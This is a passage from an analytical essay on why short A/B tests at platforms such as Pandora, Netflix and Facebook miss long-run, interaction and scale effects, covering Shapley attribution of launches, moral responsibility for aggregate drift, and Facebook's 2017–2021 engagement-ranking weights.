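The study also counted another change only if the visitor encountered it, so some of the 21.4% may reflect differences between kinds of visit rather than interactions. For example, only people who reach the checkout encounter a change to it, and they may respond to a new search layout differently from people who leave after one page, whichever version of the checkout they see. The adjusted estimates also describe what a change would do if users encountered none of the others, which matters less to a company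 that plans to launch many of them. Abbasi and colleagues accept that the consequences for business decisions may be small. They are mainly concerned about academics who use a platform's experiments to test general theories of behaviour, and they warn that their figures come from a single company.

*Policy-Aware Design of Large-Scale Factorial Experiments* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites that study as evidence that interactions "can be common in practice". It proposes that companies merge overlapping tests into one large experiment and search directly for the best combination. The number of combinations makes this difficult. A checkout page with 10 button colours, 5 payment flows, 6 pop-ups and 4 layouts has 1,200 possible versions, and 20 ranking changes that can each be on or off have more than a million.

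Their method tests a sample of the combinations and predicts the rest, assuming that a few underlying patterns explain most of the differences between them. It then discards the weakest options and uses the remaining traffic to compare the others. In an offline evaluation based on 100 million interactions at the Chinese shopping site Taobao, with 1,680 possible product bundles, it chose better bundles than the standard methods, especially when data were scarce. With this method, a ranking team would find combinations that separate tests miss. But the search still has a single objective, so it doesn't protect qualities that the objective leaves out.

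## Effects that appear after the test or beyond its users

An effect measured on a small share of users for a week or two may not last for years or hold for everyone, though the reassuring argument relies on both. People's behaviour can change as they get used to a new version, and some consequences occur only once everyone has it.

*Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) defines the long-run effect as the difference, at a later date, between having had the new version all along and having kept the baseline. This differs from the lasting effect of a temporary change, such as a marketing campaign, because a launched ranking keeps affecting people every day.

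### How effects change with time

People often respond to a feature because it is new, and the response fades as they get used to it, which Huang and colleagues call a novelty effect. The opposite is a primacy effect, in which the benefit grows because a feature becomes useful only once people are familiar with it. Pinterest spent more than a year testing badges, the small markers on an app's icon that signal something new. Sigerson and colleagues report that the badges at first raised daily users by 7%, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. Launching the badges based on the early figure would have been the right decision, but Pinterest would have overestimated the gain almost threefold.

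*Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold et al., 2015) found that Google users also become more or less willing to click on search ads depending on the quality of the ads they have already seen or clicked. Adding poor ads to a page could therefore increase clicks this week but reduce them by next year. Google responded by giving ad quality more weight in its auction and halving the number of ads on its mobile search pages.

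*Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects* (Simionato, Tonon and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to measure such learning. On the same day, an analyst compares users who have had the new version for, say, 60 days with randomly chosen users getting it for the first time. Both groups see the same thing, so a difference in their behaviour reflects what the first group has learned. The long-run effect is the effect on the first day plus the eventual effect of learning. To estimate it from a short test, analysts fit a curve such as γ + αe^(−βt), which levels off at γ as the number of days t grows.

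The number of people who use a product each day tends to respond slowly. The workshop behind the paper by Sigerson and colleagues brought together 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. On social media, participants reported, the effect of a ranking change on daily users can take around a month to reach half its eventual size. If the rest of the effect follows at the same rate, the share reached after t days is

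1 − 0.5^(t/30)

which is 15% after a week, 28% after two weeks and 98% after six months. A launch that will eventually cost the platform 0.2% of its daily users would then show a loss of only 0.03% on day 7. If the company blocks only significant harm and has a standard error of 0.1%, it would stop this launch about 5% of the time, compared with 52% if the whole loss were already visible.

The other 85% of the effect appears after the launch, when both groups in every later test have the change, so later tests don't detect it either. The long-run effects of successive launches still add up to the true total, but a sum of first-week results could miss most of it. The company could correct for the delay by multiplying each first-week estimate by 6.7, but that would also multiply the standard error by 6.7.

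Some people leave rather than adapt to a change they dislike. Suppose each group in a test has 1,000 people who click ten times a month, and extra ads in the new version drive away 100 people. If the remaining 900 still click ten times each, clicks per active user stay the same, but the group's total clicks fall by 10%.

Simionato and colleagues simulated a case like this by adding an imaginary advertising change to two weeks of real click data from 41,768 users. The change raised clicks at first but also made people leave. An ordinary analysis of the first week found a gain of 0.32 clicks, and the estimated long-run effect among active users was near zero (0.02). But over the rest of people's time on the service, expected clicks per user fell by 0.70. The simulated ads eventually drove away about a fifth of users on average, so the example shows how a company could be misled but not how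 often that happens.

### Pandora's 21-month experiment

Pandora, an American internet radio service, measured a slow response directly by varying the number of ads that listeners heard, in an experiment with almost 35 million people from June 2014 to April 2016. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes nine groups, each with 1% of listeners. The groups had three, four or six ad breaks an hour, with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads in each break. Another 10% of listeners kept the existing schedule. Advertisers didn't fill every slot, and the experiment covered only the mobile app, so the group averages ranged from 2.7 to 5.0 ads an hour.

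In the final month, the group with the fewest ads listened for 1.8% more hours than people on the existing schedule, and the group with the most ads listened for 2.9% fewer. The differences grew for about a year and settled after 12 to 15 months. A 1% increase in ads reduced listening by about 0.02% in the early estimates and by 0.07% at the end.

Most of the loss came from people who listened less often. About 18% of it came from people listening for less time on the days they used Pandora, 42% from people listening on fewer days, and 40% from people who didn't listen at all in the final month. People may give up a habit only after many small annoyances, which would explain why the effect took so long to appear.

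A short test would have shown that more ads reduce listening, but it would have underestimated the loss. A 10% increase in Pandora's ad load would reduce listening by 0.2% based on the early figures and by 0.7% based on the final ones. Under the same guardrail rule as before, a change with the smaller loss would pass about half the time, and one with the larger loss would almost never pass.

Goli and colleagues also found that more ads led more people to pay for the ad-free version. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports a second Pandora experiment, with more than seven million users over 18 months, in which the effect on subscriptions settled in less than six months but the effect on listening took more than a year. A review after six months would therefore count nearly all of the gain in subscriptions but only part of the lost listening.

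### How often effects change sign

Pandora's effect grew without changing direction, and most of the workshop participants thought this was typical. They didn't consider reversals, in which a short-run gain becomes a long-run loss or vice versa, to be a common problem. Sigerson and colleagues note that Microsoft's analysts found no experiment in which a significant result in one direction later became significant in the other. Google found that a short-run effect is usually a reasonable guide to the direction of the long-run effect.

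In the largest published comparison, *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined 1,098 changed versions of Netflix's personalization algorithms. They used each user's behaviour over the first 14 days to predict the daily average over 63 days, then compared the predicted effect with the measured one. The two methods led to the same conclusion (a significant gain, a significant loss or neither) about 95% of the time. No version that would have launched on the 14-day prediction had a significant loss over the 63 days.

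This is good evidence that frequent, large reversals are not a problem at Netflix, but the 95% agreement rate makes the two methods look more alike than they are. About 79% of the two-month results were inconclusive, so calling every test inconclusive without looking at the data would have been right about 79% of the time. The published rates are also slightly inconsistent. About 86.5% of the two-week predictions were inconclusive, 7.5 percentage points more than the two-month results, so the two could have agreed at most 92.5% of the time, not 95%.

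Agreement was lower for launches. Of the versions that would have launched on the two-week prediction, 79% had a significant gain after two months. The prediction found only 65% of the versions that would have launched on the two-month result. Zhang and colleagues still favour short tests, because a company would need only about 53% more of them to make up for the missed winners, and moving from two months to two weeks could raise its testing capacity by as much as 300%. Short tests make sense if the aim is to raise the target metric as fast as possible, but they also mean more launches with less follow-up on each.

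The 63-day average also includes the 14 days used to make the prediction. A change that raised the metric by 0.07% for two weeks and lowered it by 0.01% after that would show a small gain over 63 days. Pandora's effect, which took more than a year to settle, would still have been growing when the Netflix comparison ended.

### Quality, aggressive monetization and pricing

The workshop participants named three areas where reversals are more likely. One is "hyper monetization" in games, where a company raises revenue by charging players more aggressively and later loses revenue because players leave.

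Price changes for goods with an expiry date, such as a night in a holiday home, can also have effects that appear after the test. Suppose an Airbnb pricing algorithm raises prices for nights that are months away and lowers them as the date approaches. Airbnb may lose early bookings in the first weeks of a test, while many of the later bookings come after the test has ended. Airbnb found that this problem, which it calls lead-day bias, can give the short-run and long-run effects opposite signs. Its pricing experiments typically last four months.

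The third area, content quality and relevance, matters most for ranking. Bing once deliberately made search results less relevant for some users. At first, these users put more effort into refining their queries, which a company could mistake for greater interest. But they gradually lost confidence in Bing and came back less often.

Facebook's *minimum integrity holdout* is a longer test of the same idea. This is the group mentioned earlier, in which users were more active after a month without some of the quality terms. Cunningham and colleagues report that the terms against clickbait and against "adsfarm" pages had the largest effect. After two years, the group was less active overall than other users. The other cases, with Pinterest and Pandora for comparison, look like this:

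| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removes some quality terms | Posts viewed up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity lower after two years |
| YouTube demotes "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in the holdout after three months |
| Facebook sends only relevant notifications | Time spent falls | Time spent higher after one year |
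| Pinterest adds badges | Daily users up 7% | Daily users up 2.5% |
| Pandora plays 1% more ads | Listening down 0.02% | Listening down 0.07% |

The evidence for the reversals at Facebook and YouTube is weaker than it looks in the table. For the integrity holdout, the one-month result comes from an internal Facebook document and the two-year result from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. Cunningham and colleagues give no size for the later decline. If Facebook kept adding quality terms for everyone else, the two groups' feeds also became more different over time, so part of the change may come from that growing difference and not from a delayed response. The YouTube figures come from one of its managers, in a 2017 book. For the notification experiment, Sigerson and colleagues report only the direction of the two effects. Pandora is the only case in the table with published group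 sizes and margins of error.

The three reversals in the table are still consistent with a simple explanation. A misleading headline can get a click every time it appears, which raises the metric immediately, but each disappointment gives the reader a little less reason to open the app, and this effect builds up over months. *Ranking by engagement* (2023) observes that the posts with the highest predicted engagement very often score poorly on quality, so giving predicted engagement more weight would tend to favour the kind of posts that can cause a reversal.

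### What "rare" means across a thousand launches

At most about 148 of the Netflix versions could have shown a significant gain in the two-week prediction. Even if none of 148 independent cases reversed, the true reversal rate could be as high as about 2%, or 20 in every 1,000 launches. The real upper limit is probably higher, because versions in the same test share a baseline group and so aren't independent.

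A company's total gain on its target metric depends much more on effects that fade or grow than on effects that change sign. Suppose each of 1,000 launches shows an early gain of 0.05%, for a simple sum of 50%. If 20 of them end up as losses of 0.05%, the sum falls to 48%. If every gain instead shrinks by the same proportion as the one from Pinterest's badges, the sum falls to 18%.

Reversals are concentrated among launches that affect content quality. Suppose that only 50 of the 1,000 launches change how the ranking treats quality, and that 20 of those 50 reverse. The overall rate is still 2%, and the experts would be right to call reversals rare, but 40% of the decisions about quality would be wrong. These mistakes would also tend to favour lower-quality content, as the early numbers did in both the Facebook quality test and the YouTube test. A company that always followed such numbers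 would remove clickbait penalties and refuse to demote trashy videos.

Neither company seems to have done that here. Facebook kept the quality terms for most users, and Cunningham and colleagues say that most platforms give quality substantial weight in their rankings, which suggests they already accept some short-run loss of engagement. The danger is greater when a small change affects quality but nobody describes it as a quality change, because nobody then has a reason to wait two years for the result.

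It is hard to tell whether the known cases overstate or understate the true rate of reversals. The workshop participants thought that published research overstates it, because reversals make better stories. But companies end tests early when the results look clearly bad, which can hide reversals. If YouTube had dropped its demotion after three weeks, it would have recorded a failed idea and never learned that watch time recovers. Long experiments also tend to involve the most important changes, so they provide little evidence about ordinary ones. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that systematic public evidence on how effects develop over time is scarce.

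Short-run results can also stop predicting long-run results once teams rely on them. One participant gave the example of a company that finds a link between engagement after seven days and after 60 days. A team could then raise the seven-day figure by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but this would do little to increase the interest that had linked the two figures.

A reversal also protects quality only if lower quality eventually makes people use the product less. If they dislike what they see but keep coming back, even a ten-year test that measures activity won't reveal the problem.

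### When everyone gets the new version

A longer test doesn't help measure effects that depend on how many people have the change. Huang and colleagues' method for forecasting long-run effects assumes, like most analyses of A/B tests, that the version one user gets doesn't affect other users. This assumption can fail in several ways on a social platform.

Creators respond to what the ranking rewards. Suppose a new ranking gives angry videos 40% more views among the users who have it. In a test on 5% of users, an angry video gets only 2% more views in total, too little for its creator to notice. After the launch the gain is 40%, and creators have a good reason to make angrier videos, much as publishers and political parties adapted to Facebook's formula. If a few creators did react during the test, users in both groups would see their new videos, so the effect would cancel out when the groups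 were compared.

Users affect one another directly as well. Let a be the effect on someone's visits of having the new version, and b the effect of all their friends having it. In a test that assigns 5% of users at random, both groups have about 5% of their friends on the new version:

- users with the new version: a + 0.05b
- users with the baseline: 0.05b

A test that assigns users at random measures how a ranking change affects the people who have it, but misses how they are affected by other people having it. Suppose a change encourages sarcastic replies. Users who have it visit 0.1% more often because they enjoy arguing, but users whose friends all have it visit 0.2% less often because they get so many unpleasant replies. The test shows a gain of 0.1%, but launching the change to everyone causes a loss of 0.1%. Testing on half of all users wouldn't help, because the unpleasant replies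 would reach both groups equally and the difference between them would still be 0.1%. A company can measure much of the effect of friends by giving whole circles of friends the same version, but it then has far fewer independent groups to compare, which raises the standard error.

A test can exaggerate a gain when people compete for something scarce. Suppose a travel site has 100 rooms and 200 people who want one, split evenly into two groups. If both groups saw the same version, each would book 50 rooms. If one group gets a new version that helps people book faster, it might take 60 rooms and leave 40 for the other, so bookings look 50% higher in the test. After the launch everyone books faster, and the site still sells 100 rooms. Comments from friends can be scarce in the same way on a feed. Huang and colleagues add that a change to a marketplace can take a long time to settle, so effects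 of scale may also appear late.

### Models that learn from their own rankings

The models behind a ranking can also change after a launch without further work from engineers, because they train on records of what people did with the posts they saw. Suppose the baseline fills 2% of the feed with live video, and a new ranking raises this to 10%. During a test on 5% of users, live video makes up 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 10% = 2.4% of the posts in the training records. After the launch, it makes up 10%. The records then contain much more evidence about who likes live video, which may change the models' predictions and therefore change the feed again.

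If both groups share one model, a simple calculation shows how much a test could miss. Let d be the direct increase in live video from the new ranking, and suppose that each retraining turns a share k of the latest increase into a further increase. After the launch, the total is

d + kd + k²d + … = d / (1 − k)

as long as k is less than 1. With k = 0.5, an increase of 8 percentage points eventually becomes 16. During the test, any change in the shared model reaches both groups equally, so the difference between them stays at 8 points. The feedback could also work against the change. If the new data showed that people liked live video less than the model had predicted, k would be negative and the increase would shrink.

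Giving each group its own model may also make the test model's predictions worse than those of the launched version, because the test model trains on data from only 5% of users instead of everyone. Sigerson and colleagues mention this difficulty and list algorithms that evolve with their own data among the open problems in long-run measurement. The value of k here is invented, and the real value probably differs between models and types of content.

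### People who miss the test

Short tests also include too many of a platform's most active users. Someone who visits every day is certain to appear in a seven-day test, while someone who visits once a month, on a random day, has about a 23% chance. If a platform has equal numbers of both, daily visitors make up 81% of the people in the test. If a change makes daily visitors 0.1 percentage points more likely to stay with the platform and monthly visitors 0.2 points less likely, the test shows a gain of about 0.04 points, but the average across all users is a loss of 0.05. Pandora's experiment avoided most of this problem by running for 21 months and including new listeners as they joined.

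There is less evidence on effects of scale than on effects of time, partly because even very long tests don't measure effects of scale. Several platforms have kept small groups of users on a chronological feed for months or years. Cunningham and colleagues report that these users spent much less time on the platform and were less likely to stay. Twitter started such a group in 2016, and its members saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. But the people who wrote those posts were still writing for an audience that mostly had the ranked feed, and they might have written different posts if all of Twitter had switched to a chronological one.

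## Why an outcome is hard to trace to one launch

When a company finds that its feed has become worse in some respect over several years, it will want to know which launches were responsible. Much of the difficulty in tracing the decline to particular launches comes from measurement. But some would remain even with perfect data, because when launches interact, there is more than one reasonable way to divide the total effect among them.

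### Three ways of dividing credit

In the earlier example of two good changes that are bad together, the metric is 0 with neither change, +2 with A or B alone, and −1 with both. If both have launched, how much of the −1 is due to A?

A launch record lists each change with the difference it made when it was added. If change A launched first, it gets +2 and change B gets −3. These figures always add up to the total, but they depend on the launch order. If B had launched first, the product would be the same today, but the record would show the loss under A.

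The company could instead remove one change from the current product and measure the effect. Without A, the metric would rise from −1 to +2, so A's contribution is −3. The same reasoning gives −3 for B. The two figures sum to −6 because each includes the full effect of the conflict between the changes.

The Shapley value averages a change's contribution over every possible order in which the changes could be added. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way for players to divide their joint winnings. A adds 2 points if it comes first and subtracts 3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is −0.5, the same as B's.

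| Method | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| By order of launch (A first) | +2 | −3 | −1 |
| By removal | −3 | −3 | −6 |
| Shapley value | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

For n launches, let v(S) be the change in the metric if the product includes only the launches in the set S. The Shapley value of launch i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of launches in S. The fraction is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the launches in S come before i. For A, the possible sets are the empty one and the one containing only B, each with a probability of one half.

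*Explaining the "Why* (2026), a paper on accounting for changes in metrics, sets out four attractive properties, and this is the only rule that has all four. The shares add up to the total. A launch that never makes a difference gets zero, and two launches that always make the same difference get equal shares. If a metric is the sum of two others, a launch's share of that metric is the sum of its shares of the other two.

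These properties make the Shapley value a fair way to split a total, but not necessarily a good guide to what to do next. In an example from *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984), four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save 100 trapped miners. A fifth person could join them or go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. Joining would save nobody, because the other four would save the miners anyway, yet an equal split would credit the fifth person with 20 lives, which looks better than ten. Similarly, a company deciding whether to switch off A needs to know that the metric would rise by 3, which A's fair share of −0.5 doesn't show.

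Amazon Music used the Shapley value to divide up the combined effect of three tests of editorial content that it ran at the same time in July 2021. *Fair Effect Attribution in Parallel Online Experiments* (Buchholz, Bellini and colleagues, 2022) reports that the overall click rate was 1.27% lower than it would have been without the tests. Separate analyses put the three effects at −1.33%, −0.87% and −1.28%, none of them statistically significant. The Shapley shares were −10.19%, +7.93% and +0.99%, which, unlike the separate estimates, add up to −1.27%. The first two shares were significant. Buchholz and colleagues conclude that Amazon should switch off the first test. However, that test lowered clicks in a small group of users who had it without the other two, and the loss disappeared among the roughly 66% of users who had all three. If Amazon kept the other two, −10.19% would be a poor estimate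 of the gain from switching off the first.

Calculating the Shapley value also requires knowing the value of every combination of launches, and each new launch doubles the number of combinations. With 33 launches there are about 8.6 billion, which is more than the number of people on Earth. With 1,000 there are about 10³⁰¹. Analysts can approximate the Shapley value by sampling random orders of launches, but a single order of 1,000 launches passes through 1,001 versions of the product, almost none of which have ever been built.

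The calculation is much easier if only pairs of changes interact. A launch's Shapley value then equals the effect a test would show if each of the other changes were active for a random half of users. This is why the tests of A and B both showed −0.5 when each change went to half of users. A company could measure the Shapley values for a batch of changes this way before launching them, but not afterward, when every user has all of them.

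If effects add, all three methods give the same answer. Large interactions seem to be rare, so the choice of method matters little for most pairs of launches. The choice can still matter when changes serve much the same purpose. Hosseini mentions three machine-learning models that LinkedIn tested on nearly the same users. The standard reports gave them equal credit, but a joint analysis found that one was the main driver, with a twofold difference in attributed effect.

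### From the method to the measurement

Even if everyone agreed on a method, a typical launch would contribute too little to measure. In the running example, 1,000 launches lower an unwatched quality by 5.6%, an average of 0.0056% each. A test with a standard error of 0.1% would need about 1,300 times as many users for a loss of that size to reach two standard errors.

The company could use imprecise records to undo much of the drift without being able to say which launches caused it. If effects add and the errors for the two metrics are unrelated, reversing the 100 launches with the worst estimates for this quality would recover about 4.5 of the 5.6 percentage points and lose roughly a tenth of the gain in the company's target metric. About 16 of the 100 reversed launches would actually have improved the quality, and more than 450 that harmed it would stay in place.

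But this works only if the company can still reverse old launches. Engineers usually delete the version that a launch replaced, because otherwise they would have to keep it compatible with everything they add later. They can easily restore a ranking weight, which is a single number, but restoring an old prediction model is much harder. A stored copy was not trained on recent posts, and retraining it would use data on behaviour that all the later launches have influenced.

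Later changes may also depend on earlier ones. For example, if launch 12 adds a model that predicts sarcastic replies and launch 300 uses its predictions to demote those replies, nobody can test launch 300 without launch 12. Some of the combinations in the Shapley formula therefore have no defined value.

Switching off a launch also doesn't show what the metric would have been if the launch had never happened. Suppose A launches first and raises the metric from 0 to +2, and B then fails its test. Switching A off would return the metric to 0, so A appears to add 2 points. But if A had never launched, B would have passed its test, and the metric would be at +2 anyway.

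Outside events make tracing harder still. They affect both groups in an ordinary test, so they don't bias it, but a company investigating a long decline often starts from the overall trend, which also reflects holidays, competitors' products and the arrival of new users. Facebook never fully explained a decline in people's comments and shares in 2017. Technical changes inside a company can also make a loss hard to trace. In another of Hosseini's cases, two LinkedIn tests showed losses at the same time, and a joint analysis traced most of the problem to a platform migration. Without that analysis, the company might have stopped both tests.

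A holdout removes the influence of outside events, but it gives only one figure for the whole series of launches. A 5.6% loss could be the combined effect of 1,000 small losses or the result of a single launch.

Sigerson and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems of long experiments, which often compare a fixed version with one the company keeps updating. They suggest describing a user's behaviour as a response to the whole sequence of versions that user has had. Two people with identical feeds today may behave differently if one spent last year reading sarcastic replies. If a company can switch a single change on or off each month, a user could have any of 4,096 sequences in a year.

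The workshop left three questions open. The first is how a company can infer the long-run effect of the version it eventually settles on. The second is whether it can isolate the long-run effect of each update, perhaps using short tests of that update alone. The third is whether it can identify the most important interactions between updates. A company would need to answer the second and third questions to divide a holdout's result among the launches that contributed to it.

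### A ranking fault at Facebook

In October 2021, Facebook engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the feed. *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content over six months* (Heath, The Verge, March 2022) describes what followed, based on an internal report.

Facebook's feed was supposed to demote posts from accounts that outside fact-checkers had repeatedly flagged for misinformation. Instead it gave those posts more distribution, and their views rose by as much as 30% worldwide. The engineers couldn't find the cause. The surge faded after a few weeks and then returned several times, until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022, about five months after they first noticed the surge. An internal report traced the fault to 2019, so it had been in the system for at least 21 months before it had a noticeable effect. During the surges, Facebook also failed to properly demote probable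 nudity, violence and Russian state media.

A Meta spokesperson confirmed that the company had detected the problem five times but said it had no meaningful long-term effect on the company's metrics. That may well be true, since a large increase in views for a limited group of accounts can be small compared with all views on Facebook.

This was a single software fault, not aggregate drift, and in most respects it should have been easier to trace. The feed was doing the opposite of what its engineers intended, the effect was thousands of times larger than 0.0056%, and people were looking for the cause. But a fault does not appear in any list of launches, and an intermittent effect is harder to investigate than a constant one. The five months are therefore only a rough guide to how hard it is to trace a change in a ranking.

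Heath doesn't report what changed in October 2021. If a later change set off the old fault, the three ways of dividing credit would disagree here too. Order of launch would assign the whole 30% increase to the later change. Removal would assign all of it to both the fault and the later change, and the Shapley value would assign half to each.

### The problem of many hands

Dividing an effect among launches still leaves open who should answer for it. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this difficulty the problem of many hands. Because many officials contribute to a government's decisions in many ways, it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. People often respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the organization as a whole. Thompson thought both responses distorted the idea of responsibility and defended a personal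 view of it, in which someone is responsible for an outcome if their acts or omissions helped to cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson 2017) explains why some common excuses fail, including "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If changes A and B had both made the feed angrier, the team behind A could truthfully have said this, because B would have launched in A's place. But the team behind B could have used the same excuse, and then nobody would be responsible. Ignorance is also a weaker excuse than it seems. To be responsible, an executive doesn't have to foresee a particular mistake, only that mistakes of that kind are likely. A manager can know that hundreds of tests will miss some losses, even though a reviewer can't see a loss of 0.0056% in one test.

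Thompson accepts the main objection to personal responsibility, which is that it may not cover the whole outcome. Even after investigators have blamed each individual as much as is fair, the damage may be far greater than the sum of what those individuals did wrong. Aggregate drift is an especially hard case because every reviewer may have applied a sensible rule correctly.

Braham and van Hees show in *Voids or Fragmentation* that decision rules can create this problem. A responsibility void, in their terms, is an outcome for which no individual is responsible. Responsibility is fragmented when different people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, if no single person can force any outcome they like, a procedure can rule out voids only by allowing fragmentation. In a fragmented case at a platform, one team might be responsible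 for a fall in visits and another for a fall in shares, with no one responsible for the feed as a whole.

### Parfit on imperceptible contributions

Parfit argued that a loss can matter even if nobody can notice it, which a reviewer might doubt. In his case of the Harmless Torturers, a thousand torturers each press a button that slightly increases the pain of a thousand victims. No single press makes a noticeable difference to anyone, but together they cause severe pain. If effects too small to notice didn't count, none of the torturers would be doing anything wrong, which is absurd.

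Parfit considered two explanations of why each torturer acts wrongly. One is that each press causes a thousand tiny harms, which add up to a large one. Suppose a launch reduces the time people find worthwhile on a platform by 0.0056%. Someone who has 30 such minutes a day loses a tenth of a second of them. A billion such users together lose about 28,000 hours a day.

The other explanation is that each torturer belongs to a group that together causes great suffering. Parfit preferred it in 1984 because it doesn't require anyone to accept that a pain can get worse without the victim noticing. The difficulty is deciding who belongs to the group, which *Participation and Collective Harm* calls notoriously tricky. About 45% of the launches in the running example improve the quality that declines overall, and it would be odd to count the teams behind them among those who harmed it. In *What We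 Together Do*, an unfinished draft, Parfit (1988) withdrew the appeal to groups and relied only on the effects of single acts. One reason was that we have to know whose acts had a real effect before we can decide who belongs to the group.

That strengthens the main objection to Parfit's argument, which is that a single act may sometimes have no effect at all. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, argues that some acts have no chance of making a difference to a collective harm, and that others have a chance small enough to ignore in practice. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues against the reply that even a tiny chance of a large effect is enough reason to act.

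This objection is weaker than it looks for launches, because an effect that is zero for most users can still have a definite average across all of them. Suppose two launches raise the comment weight in Juan's feed from 2 to 4 and then from 4 to 6. The first doesn't change the order of his two posts, since the article overtakes the video only when the weight rises above 5. But the same launch applies to millions of people, and it will reverse the order of two posts for some of them.

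A more serious problem with applying Parfit's argument is that the torturers know what they are doing and produce nothing of value. A reviewer doesn't know whether a launch will raise or lower the unwatched quality, and in the example the average launch also raises the target metric by 0.028%. The argument gives reviewers a reason not to treat a small expected loss as zero. It doesn't show that they were wrong to approve the launch, because that depends on how much the gain is worth.

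### Responsibility for the decision rule

Thompson responds to the limits of individual blame by looking at who designs an organization as well as who acts within it. At a platform, that suggests looking at the people who set the decision rule. They have much more influence over the total change than any reviewer because they decide which qualities count. The effects of a rule are also easier to measure than those of a launch, as Netflix's comparison of three rules showed.

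Responsibility for a decision rule can also be hard to assign, because many people shape it. One executive may have chosen the target metric, a statistician the threshold, and a former employee the guardrails. Each team may apply its own exchange rates between metrics. The people who decide what to test also influence the outcome, because the correlation between the target metric and other qualities depends on the kinds of changes they propose. If nobody has run enough experiments to estimate that correlation, it is hard to blame anyone for failing to act on it.

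Thompson recognizes that an organization often has many designers, and that some will have left by the time a problem appears. He therefore proposes making named people responsible for monitoring the design in the future and for changing it or recommending changes. These overseers need both independence and detailed knowledge, and the two requirements can conflict. At a platform, for example, the people who understand the ranking best are likely to be those whose launches are under examination.

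This seems a better use of the decision rule than blaming the people who wrote it for everything that followed. It also leaves individual reviewers responsible for harm they knew about and approved. Thompson warns against dropping individual responsibility altogether, citing the commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001. The commission largely avoided saying which officials had failed to do what, so its report gave little guidance about which jobs needed to change.

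Investigators can also make responsibility easier to assign by describing the failure more precisely. They may find no one who made a feed angrier over two years. But if the company assigned someone to compare the current ranking with the version from two years earlier, and that person never did, that person is clearly responsible for the omission.

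## Facebook's feed from 2017 to 2021 as a test case

Outsiders probably know more about Facebook's feed than about any other large ranking system. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at the company, gave more than 1,300 internal documents to the US authorities, and journalists obtained copies. The documents include weights from the ranking formula, results of internal studies, and employees' arguments about both. The feed clearly changed between 2017 and 2021, but a change counts as aggregate drift only if it came from many launches together and nobody chose it.

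### The unexplained decline of 2017

Throughout 2017, people commented, liked and reshared less on Facebook. They had also been writing fewer posts of their own for years, and nothing the company tried seemed to help. Hagey and Horwitz report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that several teams studied the problem, but a data scientist wrote in 2020 that they "never really figured out why metrics declined". Their best guess was that video and other professional material had become too prominent relative to ordinary people's posts.

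An employee suggested another possible cause in "Is Ranking Good?", an internal presentation from May 2018 that Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin describe in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*. The employee answered "Probably", but complained that people at Facebook often took the value of ranking as "an article of faith" because so many experiments supported it.

The argument was that better ranking makes people less selective about friends. In an unranked feed, anyone who accepts a dull acquaintance as a friend has to scroll past their posts. A ranked feed hides those posts, so the better the ranking, the less reason people have to decline a request. They end up accepting almost anyone, and they share fewer personal things with the resulting audience.

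If this is right, it is a good example of aggregate drift. Each ranking change would have passed its test because people used Facebook more, while friend lists slowly got worse and personal posts declined without anyone deciding that they should. But colleagues disagreed in the comments, and an ordinary experiment can't settle the question. In February 2018 Facebook switched ranking almost entirely off for 0.05% of users. According to Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021), their engagement fell significantly and they hid 50% more posts. These users still had the friend lists they had built under ranking, so the test can't show what they or their friends would have posted if Facebook had never ranked the feed.

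### A new formula in just over a month

Facebook responded to the decline by giving more weight to interactions that seemed to take more effort or express more feeling. Merrill and Oremus (2021) revealed in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that from 2017 the formula counted each of the new emoji reactions ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry") as five likes. In public, the company said only that reactions counted "a little more than likes".

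That November, the managers of the feed adopted a new goal called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, describes how staff chose its weights in little more than a month. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful. They also used experiments that gave some posts a few extra likes or comments to estimate how much more people would post in response. The resulting points changed several times over the next three years:

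| Signal | Value in early 2018 | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 4 later in 2018, then 1.5 in 2020; from autumn 2020, "angry" 0, "love" and "sad" 2 |
| Reshare without text | 5 | 1.5 in 2020 |
| Significant comment or message | 30 | Comments stayed far above other signals in 2020 |
| Live video | Multiplier of up to 600 (start date unknown) | Capped at 60 in January 2021 |

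Facebook counted a comment as "significant" if it had at least five different words or symbols. It also multiplied the points by a factor based on how close the users were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

These weights greatly favour posts that start arguments. In the earlier example, an angry tone added 0.02 to a post's score when a comment counted as two likes, but it adds 0.86 when a comment counts as 30.

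Hagey and Horwitz describe the points as a way to measure success. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Narayanan, 2023) reconstructs a ranking formula that also uses them, multiplying the points for each interaction by its predicted probability. A launch could therefore succeed by increasing the interactions that the formula already rewarded.

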